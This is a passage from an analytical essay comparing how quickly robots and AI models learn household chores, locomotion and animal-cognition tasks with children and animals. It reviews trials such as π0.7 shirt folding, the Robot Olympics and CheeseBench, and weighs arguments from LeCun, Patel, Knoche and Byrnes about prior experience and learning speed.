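| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use was limited to uniform items such as towels |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | The best robot often failed on its first try |

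"Validated in lab" means robots have shown most of the necessary skills fairly reliably in controlled settings. None of the six tasks reached the next level, a pilot deployment. Robots that mainly have to travel, such as delivery robots, did much better, partly because a small error, such as ten centimeters, matters less when crossing a room than when reaching for a glass.

The review treats adapting to new homes, objects and tasks as the main bottleneck. A factory owner can arrange the building around a robot, but a home changes whenever the family buys new pans or moves the furniture. Household robots are two to ten times slower than people, but speed matters less because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work.

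Helix 2.5 adds evidence about the two kinds of work that were already rated highest. It falls well short of 90% reliability, the level at which Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that folds laundry and cleans could find a large market even at about $20,000.

The trial didn't include loading a dishwasher, and Rivière and Denain found that Figure had shown no dishwasher loading in new kitchens. So even the easier version of LeCun's example, a familiar chore in an unfamiliar kitchen, has not been tested the way Figure tested towels and beds.

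Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a higher failure rate, 88%, from Stanford University's AI Index. That rate can't be compared directly with Figure's 44%, because an overall rate depends on which chores and robots are tested and how much training the robots had. Figure chose three chores and trained for each.

### How much training a new chore takes

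Benjie Holson's proposed "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of everyday tasks such as unlocking a door with a key, give some idea of how much training a robot needs for each additional chore. Physical Intelligence ran its own tests of π0.6 on these tasks, as eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes. For most tasks the company collected less than nine hours of new recordings, according to Rivière and Denain, and the robot succeeded about 52% of the time on average.

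Nine hours is less practice than LeCun cites for a learner driver, although π0.6 also had its earlier training to build on. Other skills have taken much more. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of shoe lacing, which it managed 70% of the time. For a messier version, the robot had 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded 40% of the time. The robotics company Skild AI says it taught a robot to water plants with less than an hour of human demonstrations, but it has released very little footage.

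Rivière and Denain's standard for cooking is closer to what people expect of a child. It requires a robot that can already make a couple of kinds of sandwich to learn another from fewer than ten demonstrations. No one had tried this with a robot when they wrote.

### Robots at work and the people who help them

The household robots in common use are vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, each built for a single job. Figure's humanoid is not on sale to consumers.

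Outside the home, some robots do a narrow job with little help. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. In a separate 24-hour test, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. These robots handle stacks of nearly identical items, and people still do the rest of the laundry.

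Loki Robotics does less predictable work, cleaning offices and campuses with wheeled robots. The company says the robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. In a demonstration, one robot took about ten times as long as a person would to take a trash bag out of a building by elevator, and it couldn't close the bag because it has only one arm.

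The Norwegian-American company 1X is taking orders for a home robot, NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month. It says American deliveries will start in 2026 and NEO will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can schedule an expert to supervise the robot remotely during unfamiliar or complicated jobs. Market Business News points out that buyers therefore need to know when an operator connects, what the robot records and how 1X uses the recordings.

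This arrangement may suit a customer who only wants the chores done, but it makes NEO's finished chores hard to use as evidence about AI. If an expert guides the robot through its first attempt at a new chore, the expert supplies the ability that LeCun says machines lack. A count of expert interventions per chore, like California's figures on how often Waymo's cars stop for help, would show how much of the work NEO does by itself.

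## People and AI models learning chores on the same robot

A robot may drop a plate because its hands are poor or because its policy controls good hands badly. Only a bad policy would support LeCun's argument, which is about intelligence. A ten-year-old has sensitive fingertips and a hand that fits inside a sleeve, while many household robots have only a pair of grippers.

Having a person operate the same robot can help separate the two explanations. If she can do the chore, the hardware is good enough, and a policy that fails at it lacks skill. If she fails too, the cause is less clear, because the controls may be limiting what she can do.

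Those controls are crude. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, by Benjie Holson, explains that operators usually either move a second copy of the robot's arms, which the robot mirrors, or wear a headset and use handheld controllers. They generally can't feel how hard the robot is pushing or what it is touching, and they can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Holson estimated from videos that the precision is one to three centimeters. The hardware can therefore do at least as well as a person operating it this way, and an AI policy could in principle do better.

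### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence made this comparison in April 2026 with its model π0.7. The robot was a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms the company had used to record people folding laundry. The model's training on the UR5e included other tasks but no folding.

For the human side of the test in the technical paper *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues recruited ten operators from the most experienced 2% of the company's staff. The operators averaged about 375 hours of teleoperation. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e before, though some may have used it for other tasks. Each made three attempts without any practice.

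Every attempt started with a T-shirt lying flat on a table. The operator or model earned one point for each of three folds if the edges lined up within five inches, and up to three more points for the quality of the result. Only a full score of six counted as success.

| | Success rate | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

The success rates are nearly the same, but the test is too small to show that the operators and the model are equally good. With 30 attempts, the operators' true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The reported figure also doesn't quite fit the description, since 24 successes out of 30 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. Ai and colleagues don't say how many attempts the robot made. If it also made about 30, the two true rates could differ by 20 percentage points in either direction.

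The model's failures appear to have been worse than people's. A successful attempt earns 100% of the points, so the averages imply that people earned about 53% of the points when they failed and the model about 28%. The figure for people is based on only about six failed attempts.

The model did more than copy the movements in its training data. On the smaller robot, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from straight above, which better suits the position of that robot's arms.

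The test is good evidence that both the operators and π0.7 can succeed on their first attempt with a new robot body, but not that they learn equally fast. The operators would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice, while π0.7 would have needed further training, and the test ended before either could happen.

### Learning from bad recordings

π0.7 achieves its results partly because it can learn from clumsy attempts. A policy that imitates a mixture of good and bad demonstrations tends to produce something in between, so engineers usually discard the bad ones. Ai and colleagues kept them, labeled each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked the parts where the robot made a mistake. At run time they ask the model for fast work of quality 5 with no mistakes. The recordings include both successful and failed attempts by earlier versions of the company's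 policies.

Models trained with the labels kept improving as the training data grew from the best 30% of the laundry recordings to the best 50%, then 80%, then all of them. Without the labels, adding the lower-quality recordings could make a model worse.

The version that folded shirts on the UR5e also used a world model, which takes the current camera images and the next subtask and generates pictures of how the scene should look when that subtask is done. The policy then produces movements to reach that state. The world model generates new pictures at least every four seconds or so. Unlike LeCun's version, it doesn't compare possible actions, but its pictures noticeably improved folding.

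### Coaching a robot to use an air fryer

π0.7 could also do some short tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded for its training, such as pushing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues give success rates of 60–80% for new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found far lower rates when staff at 124 sites made up the tasks. Physical Intelligence chose its own, which may account for some of the difference.

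Longer tasks were harder. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's post about the model, a robot was told to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". It made a few false starts and did part of the job but didn't finish. It did much better when a person coached it through the steps, telling it to grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, and close the air fryer.

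The paper and the post describe a change from one general request to live coaching, which is much more help than better wording. Neither gives the figures in a report that rewording the instructions raised success on this task from 5% to 95%.

The coach decided the order of the steps, which hand to use and when to move on. The model had to recognize the objects and produce every movement. The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, did very badly on the same tasks even with coaching, which shows that the model's share of the work was substantial. Holson also thinks the coach's share is the easier one. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said that language models could already put the steps of making tea in order two or three years earlier, and that the real challenge was picking up the teapot and filling it.

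Physical Intelligence then replaced the coach with a second program trained on the coach's instructions from several sessions. On five tasks, including loading the air fryer and toasting a bagel, the robot did roughly as well with this program as with a human coach. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot through any of these tasks.

This kind of coaching is closer than imitation to how a child learns a chore, since an adult explains the job and the child supplies the movements. But a ten-year-old could probably use the air fryer at the first request, or after one explanation. π0.7 failed at the first request and needed repeated coaching and then more training before it could do the task alone.

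It is also uncertain how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in someone's home, and some related ones in a public collection. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't be certain which tasks are new to the model. The same is true of the child, who may never have used an air fryer but has opened hundreds of drawers. The more important question is whether varied earlier experience helps, and they tested this directly. Removing the 20% of robot recordings with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

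### The Robot Olympics

Holson's contest, mentioned in the last section, has 15 chores in five events, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each. The robot must work by itself and be filmed without cuts, and it may take up to ten times as long as Holson did. He wanted tasks that required better touch, stronger grips or more precise fingers than robots had at the time.

About three months later, Physical Intelligence made its attempt by fine-tuning a model based on π0.6 (*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, 2025).

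| Event | Chores the robot did | Chores its gripper couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing door | |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out, folding an inside-out T-shirt | Hanging a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich, cleaning a window | |
| Fingertips | Using a dog-waste bag | Peeling an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Washing a greasy pan, cleaning peanut butter off its fingers, wiping a counter | |

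The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. The robot could peel the orange only with a tool, which breaks the rules. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15 chores, a count that seems to include the orange. Some of the other chores were slightly easier than the original versions. For example, the robot picked its key up from a table, but Holson's rules require someone to drop the keys into its hand.

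The failures with the sleeve and the orange were clearly due to hardware, so no improvement in the policy would have fixed them. People had demonstrated the ten other chores through the robot's arms, so the robot was physically able to do them, but the policies still failed about half the time. Most of those failures were therefore probably due to the policies. To be sure, one would need to know how often the operators failed at the same chores.

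Holson learned on a visit that the company's robots have no sense of force, which he had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require. The robots rely on cameras, including ones close to the fingers, which show the knife bending and the bread squashing. A person with numb hands can do some chores by watching closely, and with enough demonstrations a policy can apparently learn to do the same. So the lack of touch limited the robots less than he had thought it would. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

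### Hours of demonstrations and hours of lessons

The sock chore took about eight hours of recordings, less than half of LeCun's figure of twenty hours for driving practice. Earlier training on robots made this possible. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that lacked this training. That model never succeeded at any of the chores and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the policies that had the training.

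But an hour of demonstrations is quite different from an hour of driving lessons. Demonstration hours measure how long a skilled person spent showing the robot what to do, whereas in a driving lesson the learner makes mistakes and the instructor corrects them.

The recordings are also repetitive. Holson says the usual method is to record a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. At 30 seconds each, eight hours would hold 960 demonstrations. Few children need that many to learn how to turn a sock inside out.

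People and robots also differ in what they can do after training. After twenty hours, a teenager can steer along streets she has never seen. Holson warns that the robots in the videos might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock. He estimates that each step toward generalization takes about ten times as much data. At that rate, a policy that needed eight hours of data for one sock on one table might need 80 hours to handle other tables and 800 to handle other socks as well.

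His rule is only a rough impression, and shirt folding on the UR5e is a counterexample, because π0.7 adapted to a new robot with no extra folding data. The model also made peanut butter sandwiches, turned T-shirts the right way out and went through self-closing doors about as well as policies fine-tuned for each chore. But its training already included recordings of those chores, so these results are better evidence that one model can have many skills than that it can learn a new one quickly.

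### How fast people learn to operate a robot

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel claims that a person can learn to operate any humanoid or robot arm "within hours". He concludes that AI's slow learning, rather than the robots' bodies, keeps robots from doing useful work everywhere. He adds that even millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

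The shirt-folding test only partly supports him. People who already knew how to teleoperate could do a delicate job on an awkward robot without any practice on it. But Ai and colleagues picked these operators to provide the strongest human comparison they could. The test doesn't show how much of their 375 hours of experience they needed, or how a beginner would do after an afternoon.

Holson's own experience suggests that "any" is too strong. In 2008 he worked on a robot hand with 22 independently moving joints, about as many as the hand of Tesla's humanoid has, and found it extremely hard to control. The robot's other hand was a big two-fingered gripper, which he ended up using for most tasks.

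Patel's claim also depends on what counts as operating a robot. Picking up a cup might take minutes to learn, but folding a shirt reliably could take far longer. The experienced operators still failed about one in five attempts at a job that most adults can do by hand nearly every time. Since they knew how to fold a shirt, most of those failures probably came from the arms, the controls or a lack of practice with them.

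That complicates Patel's conclusion that intelligence, rather than the robot's body, is the main obstacle. The policies often failed at Olympic chores that people had done through the same robot, which fits his view. But on the UR5e, people did no better than the model, so matching human skill at the controls would not make that robot fold shirts reliably.

To test his claim properly, researchers would have beginners operate several different robots and record their success rate after each hour of practice. The beginners would also do the same chores with their bare hands, and again while holding a pair of grippers like the robot's. The difference between bare hands and handheld grippers would show how much the gripper lowers performance, and the difference between handheld grippers and the robot would show the effect of the robot's arms and controls. Researchers could then train a policy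 on the same robots and chores and count every hour of data it used.

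## Cats, rats and newborn animals compared with robots

LeCun also compares machines with animals, which have physical skills but no language. "We can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence," he said, as quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. According to Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026), he told BBC News in 2026 that even the most advanced AI systems are less capable than a laboratory rat at understanding the physical world.

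Nobody can test these claims as they stand, because there is no common scale of intelligence for cats and robots. But biologists have measured many of the abilities involved, so we can compare how well robots and animals cross unfamiliar ground, judge a leap, keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, or work out which string is tied to the food (cats do badly at this last task).

### Crossing unfamiliar ground

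In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues took a four-legged robot on an hour-long hike in the Alps, which it finished in about the time recommended for people. They had trained its control policy in simulation and never on that path. The policy combined a map of the ground ahead with what the robot sensed through its legs, and relied on the legs when snow or tall grass hid the real surface.

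Later robots run and climb as well as walk. Kim, Oh and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, describe one in *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025). One part of its software chooses footholds and another moves the legs to reach them. The robot ran along a vertical wall, jumped a gap of 1.3 meters and crossed stepping stones at about four meters a second.

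*Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026), by Wu, Huang and colleagues, does something similar with a two-legged robot. They used recordings of people vaulting and climbing to train a policy for each skill in simulation, then combined these into a single policy that works from a depth camera. A person sets the direction and speed, and the policy determines whether the robot steps over an obstacle, vaults it or climbs it. The robot climbed an obstacle 1.25 meters high, 96% of its own height.

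LeCun's "as smart as a house cat" comparison is weakest on crossing rough ground, such as a boulder field. Robots have improved so much at this that they are close to matching a cat, and they can now do it on the first attempt in places they have never been. But a cat can also squeeze through a fence, climb a tree and walk along a narrow rail, all with the same body and without an engineer choosing the skills in advance.

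### Judging a leap

A squirrel has to judge where to leap from a thin branch. Each step outward shortens the gap, but the branch also bends more and absorbs more of the squirrel's push. In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) built artificial branches to see how free-ranging fox squirrels handle this trade-off. The branches were equally thick, so the squirrels couldn't see which ones bent most.

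On the stiffest branch, some squirrels went so far out before leaping that the remaining gap was shorter than their bodies. On the bendiest branch, they took off early and crossed more than three body lengths. In a model fitted to their choices, how much the branch bent had about six times as much weight as the gap distance.

The researchers then made five squirrels jump from a steel beam 2.9 times as bendy as anything in the first experiment. The squirrels missed their intended landing height by up to half a body length, but the errors shrank over five attempts, mainly because they changed their takeoff speed. None fell, and when a squirrel came in too high or too low, it caught the perch and swung over or under it.

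In another experiment, the squirrels usually kicked off a wall beside the gap before landing when they leaped a meter or more, which Hunt and colleagues hadn't expected. Most of these kicks slowed them down, and squirrels that were moving faster when they reached the wall lost more speed.

The KAIST robot can jump nearly as far as the longest of these leaps, 1.5 meters. But the obstacles in both its tests and the humanoid experiment were rigid, so neither robot had to learn how much its takeoff point would bend. Engineers usually prepare robots for unfamiliar surfaces by varying the ground in simulation. A robot that met a beam far outside that range might need more training, while the squirrels needed five leaps to adjust.

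The squirrels were already good at jumping, and Hunt and colleagues describe their improvement over those five leaps as recalibration of an existing skill. The five leaps therefore don't measure how long it takes to learn to jump. For a fair comparison, a robot that already has a good jumping policy should also get five leaps from a flexible beam suited to its weight, with falls counted from the first leap.

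### Cats, strings and rattling boxes

Cats are much less impressive at working out what is connected to what. Whitt, Douglas and Osthaus (2009), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) do not show causal understanding*, gave fifteen cats a treat that they could reach only by pulling a string. According to a summary of the results quoted in The JC, a British newspaper, the cats had no trouble with a single string. With two parallel strings, only one of which led to food, no cat consistently chose correctly, although dogs had done so in earlier tests. When the two strings crossed, one cat chose the wrong string every time and the others did no better than chance.

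The cat that was always wrong may have pulled whichever string ended nearest the food. *Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica) solve multiple-string problems* reports that crows, parrots, monkeys and apes use this rule too. Full understanding of strings is rare among animals, and researchers have suggested it only for ravens and some primates. Cats also like pulling string for its own sake, which could hide some of their understanding.

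Cats do better when they can listen. In a Japanese experiment described by the mathematics magazine Plus, researchers shook a container and then turned it over. The cats expected something to fall out if they had heard a rattle. Great apes have failed similar tests. Cats use their hearing to hunt mice in the dark, so this may be a specialized skill.

The evidence for rats is also mixed. Several experiments suggest they understand how a tool and food are related in space. But *Rats' (Rattus norvegicus) tool manipulation ability exceeds simple patterned behavior* points out that the rats in earlier studies might have succeeded by repeating a response they had learned in a similar situation.

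These results make LeCun's standard less demanding than it sounds. A robot that pulled the wrong one of two crossed strings would do no worse than a cat, though most people can pick the right one.

### Animal tests for AI programs

The Animal-AI project turned laboratory tests for animals into a video game so people and AI programs could take them. The player moves around a walled arena and sees only what is in front of it. It usually has to reach a green ball, which may be behind a wall, up a ramp or inside a tunnel. In a 2019 competition, entrants could train their programs with all the objects that might appear, but the organizers kept the tasks secret.

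*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 30 of the programs with 52 children aged six to ten on 40 tasks. The median child earned 63% of the possible points and the median program 35%. The programs did about as well as the children at reaching food in the open and choosing the better of two rewards. They did much worse than the children at taking detours and keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did badly when they had to use a tool.

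The children had twice as long per task, to allow for slower reactions and the limits of playing on a computer screen. But the extra time doesn't explain why changing the colors of the walls, floor and ceiling affected the programs' scores on a simple task. The programs had apparently learned to rely on details irrelevant to reaching the ball.

Two years later, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks, without any special training. The children did better at every level of difficulty, and the models had little success beyond the two easiest levels. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

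The controls put the models at a disadvantage. A model had to write a short script, such as "turn 90 degrees and go ten steps", and it got a new picture only after the whole script had run, so it could turn past the ball without seeing it. It could run at most 30 scripts per task. The models might have scored higher with better controls, and all three are now more than two years old, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models.

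*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested newer models on nine standard rat and mouse experiments, converted into mazes drawn with text characters. The instructions didn't state the goal, so the models had to discover it from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with a reference figure of 78.9% for rodents.

In one maze with food in four of its eight arms, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with about 70% for mice. Most of the leading models succeeded only 10–40% of the time in the shuttle box, where an animal has to learn that a signal means a shock is coming and cross to the other side. The reference figure for rats is 70%. A much simpler program, which learns a table of which action works best in each situation, succeeded every time in the shuttle box but never in the mazes that test spatial learning.

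The models' overall lead over rodents is doubtful. No rodents took these versions of the tests, so Bugaud estimated their scores from published learning curves. Each model's score also comes from whichever of three maze formats it did best on. Using only the standard overhead map lowers scores by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%. In the water maze, a mouse must remember where an underwater platform is, but the text map shows the model where it is.

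The models didn't have to see, balance or swim either. CheeseBench is therefore better evidence that AI can discover a rule from rewards than that it understands the physical world as well as a rat does.

Tests that use video come closer to what LeCun means. *PhysVista* (2026) tested models that take in both images and text, and found that they recognize what is in a scene well but still only partly understand its physics. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, produced 1.5 million training examples to teach video generators that hidden objects still exist and that solid objects can't pass through each other.

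### Skills present at birth

A foal can stand within a couple of hours of birth, and robots have learned to walk about as quickly. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues put a four-legged robot on its back with an untrained policy. In about an hour, without any practice in a simulator, it learned to roll over, stand up and walk. It learned a world model from its own movements and practiced inside that model, much as LeCun recommends.

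Robots can also learn to walk quickly without a world model. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine taught the same kind of robot to walk in about 20 minutes with reinforcement learning alone, though the task was easier because the robot didn't also have to learn to roll over and stand.

A foal is born with circuits in its spinal cord that produce the rhythm of walking, so its first hours are not comparable with the robot's. Its first wobbly steps mostly adjust a skill it inherited. The robot in *DayDreamer* started with no walking skill, so it learned more in its hour of training than the foal did. But a day-old foal can gallop, and neither robot came close to that.

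A fairer comparison for the foal is a robot that trained in simulation and walks the first time its makers switch it on. Simulated practice gives the robot its skill before its first physical step, as evolution does for the foal.

Some knowledge of objects may also be innate. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised chicks without letting them see one object hide another. When an object the chicks had imprinted on disappeared, they preferred to look behind a screen big enough to conceal it. Cats are harder to assess because kittens are born blind and take weeks to walk well, so growth, practice and inheritance all contribute to what an adult cat can do.

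### How much a genome can hold

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behavior is largely innate. His examples include spiders that are ready to hunt when they are born and squirrels that can jump between trees within months of birth. He attributes these abilities to brain wiring produced by evolution rather than to an exceptionally good method of learning.

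A genome can't specify a large brain one connection at a time. The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Identifying the neuron at the end of one connection takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits, so a complete list would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. The list of connections would be roughly 600,000 times too long to fit.

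Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to your nearest neighbors" takes little space but can wire millions of neurons. He and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They compressed the connections of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, then rebuilt the networks from the compressed version. Without any new training, some of the rebuilt networks performed almost as well as the originals.

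In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel uses the size of the genome to reach a different conclusion, though he is not answering Zador in particular. He is responding to the common objection that it is unfair to compare one person's experience with all the data an AI model needs, because evolution gave people the equivalent of a huge training run. Patel replies that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, 1–2% of which codes for proteins, while leading AI models take up terabytes. The genome therefore has no room for such a model's trained parameters.

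He thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters (settings that control how learning proceeds) and loss functions (which define what the learner tries to improve). On this view, the brain's equivalent of training its parameters still happens within a lifetime.

His figure of three gigabytes for the genome is roughly the size of the sequence stored as a text file, with one byte per letter. Two bits per letter are enough, which brings the sequence under 0.8 gigabytes and strengthens his case against an inherited model of that size.

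But walking takes far fewer parameters than writing essays. A typical small network for a four-legged robot, with 48 inputs, three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 12 outputs for the joints, has about 190,000 connection weights. At two bytes each, they take up 0.4 megabytes. That is about one two-thousandth of the genome, and it would fit even in the 8 to 15 megabytes that code for proteins. The genome therefore isn't too small to hold the equivalent of a walking policy, although genes don't store weights like this and also have to build the rest of the body.

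Patel's argument therefore counts against the idea that people inherit anything like a trained language model, but not against inherited physical skills. The foal is good evidence that evolution supplies more than settings and goals. No one inherits the ability to drive, because cars are too recent, but a learner driver may well inherit much of her ability to see movement and judge distance.

Zador's argument doesn't establish how much of this ability is innate, so we can't use it to convert evolution into hours of practice to add to the teenager's twenty. Counting every ancestor's life as practice would give an enormous total, but the genome can pass on less than a gigabyte of information from all those lives.

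Patel also has a reply that doesn't depend on the genome's size. He asks why, even if a model's first huge training run only makes up for evolution, each further skill still takes so much data. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Physical Intelligence's sock-turning robot supports his point, because it needed hours of new demonstrations even after its earlier training.

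## How much earlier experience explains fast human learning

A learner driver has spent sixteen years seeing and moving before her first lesson, while many AI driving programs start with no experience. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche writes that people don't learn to drive in thirty hours but "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". He thinks most of the apparent gap in learning speed between people and AI comes from unfair comparisons of this kind.

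By contrast, Patel argues in a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a teenager needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of experience as training data.

If earlier experience fully explains how quickly the teenager learns to drive, a machine with similar experience should learn as fast using today's methods. If it explains only part of her speed, those methods are missing something, as LeCun believes.

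### Counting from birth

LeCun puts a child's waking hours by the age of four at 16,000. Twelve more years at about 16 hours a day bring the total to nearly 90,000 hours by sixteen. Twenty hours of driving practice adds very little to that total. The table compares the 90,000 hours with totals for several driving programs, converted from miles to hours at 30 miles an hour. The Tesla mileage is Knoche's figure.

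| What counts as the machine's experience | Miles | Hours | Multiple of 90,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's road driving by October 2018 | 10 million | 330,000 | 4 |
| Waymo's driverless miles by June 2026 | 271.3 million | 9 million | 100 |
| Waymo's simulated driving by October 2018 | Almost 7 billion | 230 million | 2,600 |
| Tesla customers' driving with its driver-assistance software | 10 billion | 330 million | 3,700 |

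Patel doesn't show his calculation, but only the last two totals fall within his range. Tesla's total is all the driving it could use, which may be far more than its program needed. Waymo's simulated miles are more like practice, though people disagree about whether simulation should count.

When Waymo put its first driverless fleet into use, it had about 16,500 times as many hours of driving as a teenager who has spent twenty hours on the road, but only about four times as many as her 90,000 waking hours since birth. The second comparison favors Knoche's argument, but the teenager spent most of her waking hours at school, at meals or in front of a screen, while Waymo's cars spent all of their hours in traffic. The cars also had lidar, detailed maps and many hand-written rules. Nobody knows how many hours of playing with blocks would help a driver as much as an hour on the road, so we can't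 use these totals to work out how much the earlier experience helped.

### Eighteen years of experience and thirty hours of driving

Byrnes accepts that comparing the teenager's driving practice with Waymo's data is unfair. He suggests a fairer test, in which any general learning program that researchers already know how to build would spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then get thirty hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says no existing program would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he thinks somebody would have done this already, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

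In reply, Knoche concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations. But he doubts that Byrnes's approach would be easier, partly because the resulting program might be too big for a car's computer. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This larger version would need more than 1,000 times the memory in Tesla's current cars.

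Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours. That is one-nineteenth of Waymo's road driving by 2018, but nearly 600 times the thirty hours in Byrnes's challenge. So even Knoche, who thinks existing methods are mostly adequate, isn't predicting that they would let a machine learn as fast as a teenager.

Nobody has done it, and Byrnes infers from this that nobody can. The inference is reasonable because carmakers have a strong incentive to try, but a failed attempt would be better evidence. Smaller experiments can show how much prior knowledge speeds up learning by taking it away from people or giving it to a program.

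### Taking prior knowledge away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues disguised the contents of a simple game. The player has to fetch a key and carry it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers told players the controls but not the goal. They made several versions with the same layout and solution, and 120 new players tried each one.

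| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
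| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped less than two broader assumptions, that anything standing out from the background is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies seem to acquire the broader assumptions first. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months but can't quickly recognize particular objects until about eighteen months.

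The disguised games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, the researchers gave a reinforcement-learning program a smaller game with similar disguises. Most of the disguises made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has the assumption that they do built in.

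These results show that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but they don't show that it explains the whole gap. On a small game without disguises, people needed about 3,000 inputs, made in just under a minute, while the program needed about 4 million. At the same rate, twenty minutes on the fully disguised game would be about 60,000 inputs. So even without most of their visual clues, people needed over 60 times fewer inputs on a larger game than the program needed on the small one.

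This comparison is rough. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers had to raise the pay, and the average probably leaves out the players who struggled most. The program is also old, and newer ones learn faster.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

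### Giving human assumptions to a program

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse. Their program, EMPA, starts out assuming that the world contains objects of different kinds, that some objects move or chase others, and that things happen when objects touch, but it learns the rules of each new game from experience.

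EMPA considers possible descriptions of the game, written in a simple programming language. A description might include the rule that touching a red block destroys the player, or that the player wins when no blue blocks remain. With only ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible descriptions. EMPA rates each description it considers by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

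Here θ is a description, *s* is everything that has happened on the screen and *a* is the player's actions. A description becomes more probable if it predicted what happened. EMPA starts with all descriptions equally likely, so one collision can rule out an enormous number of them. It then plans using the most probable description. To learn more, it brings together kinds of object that it has never seen touch.

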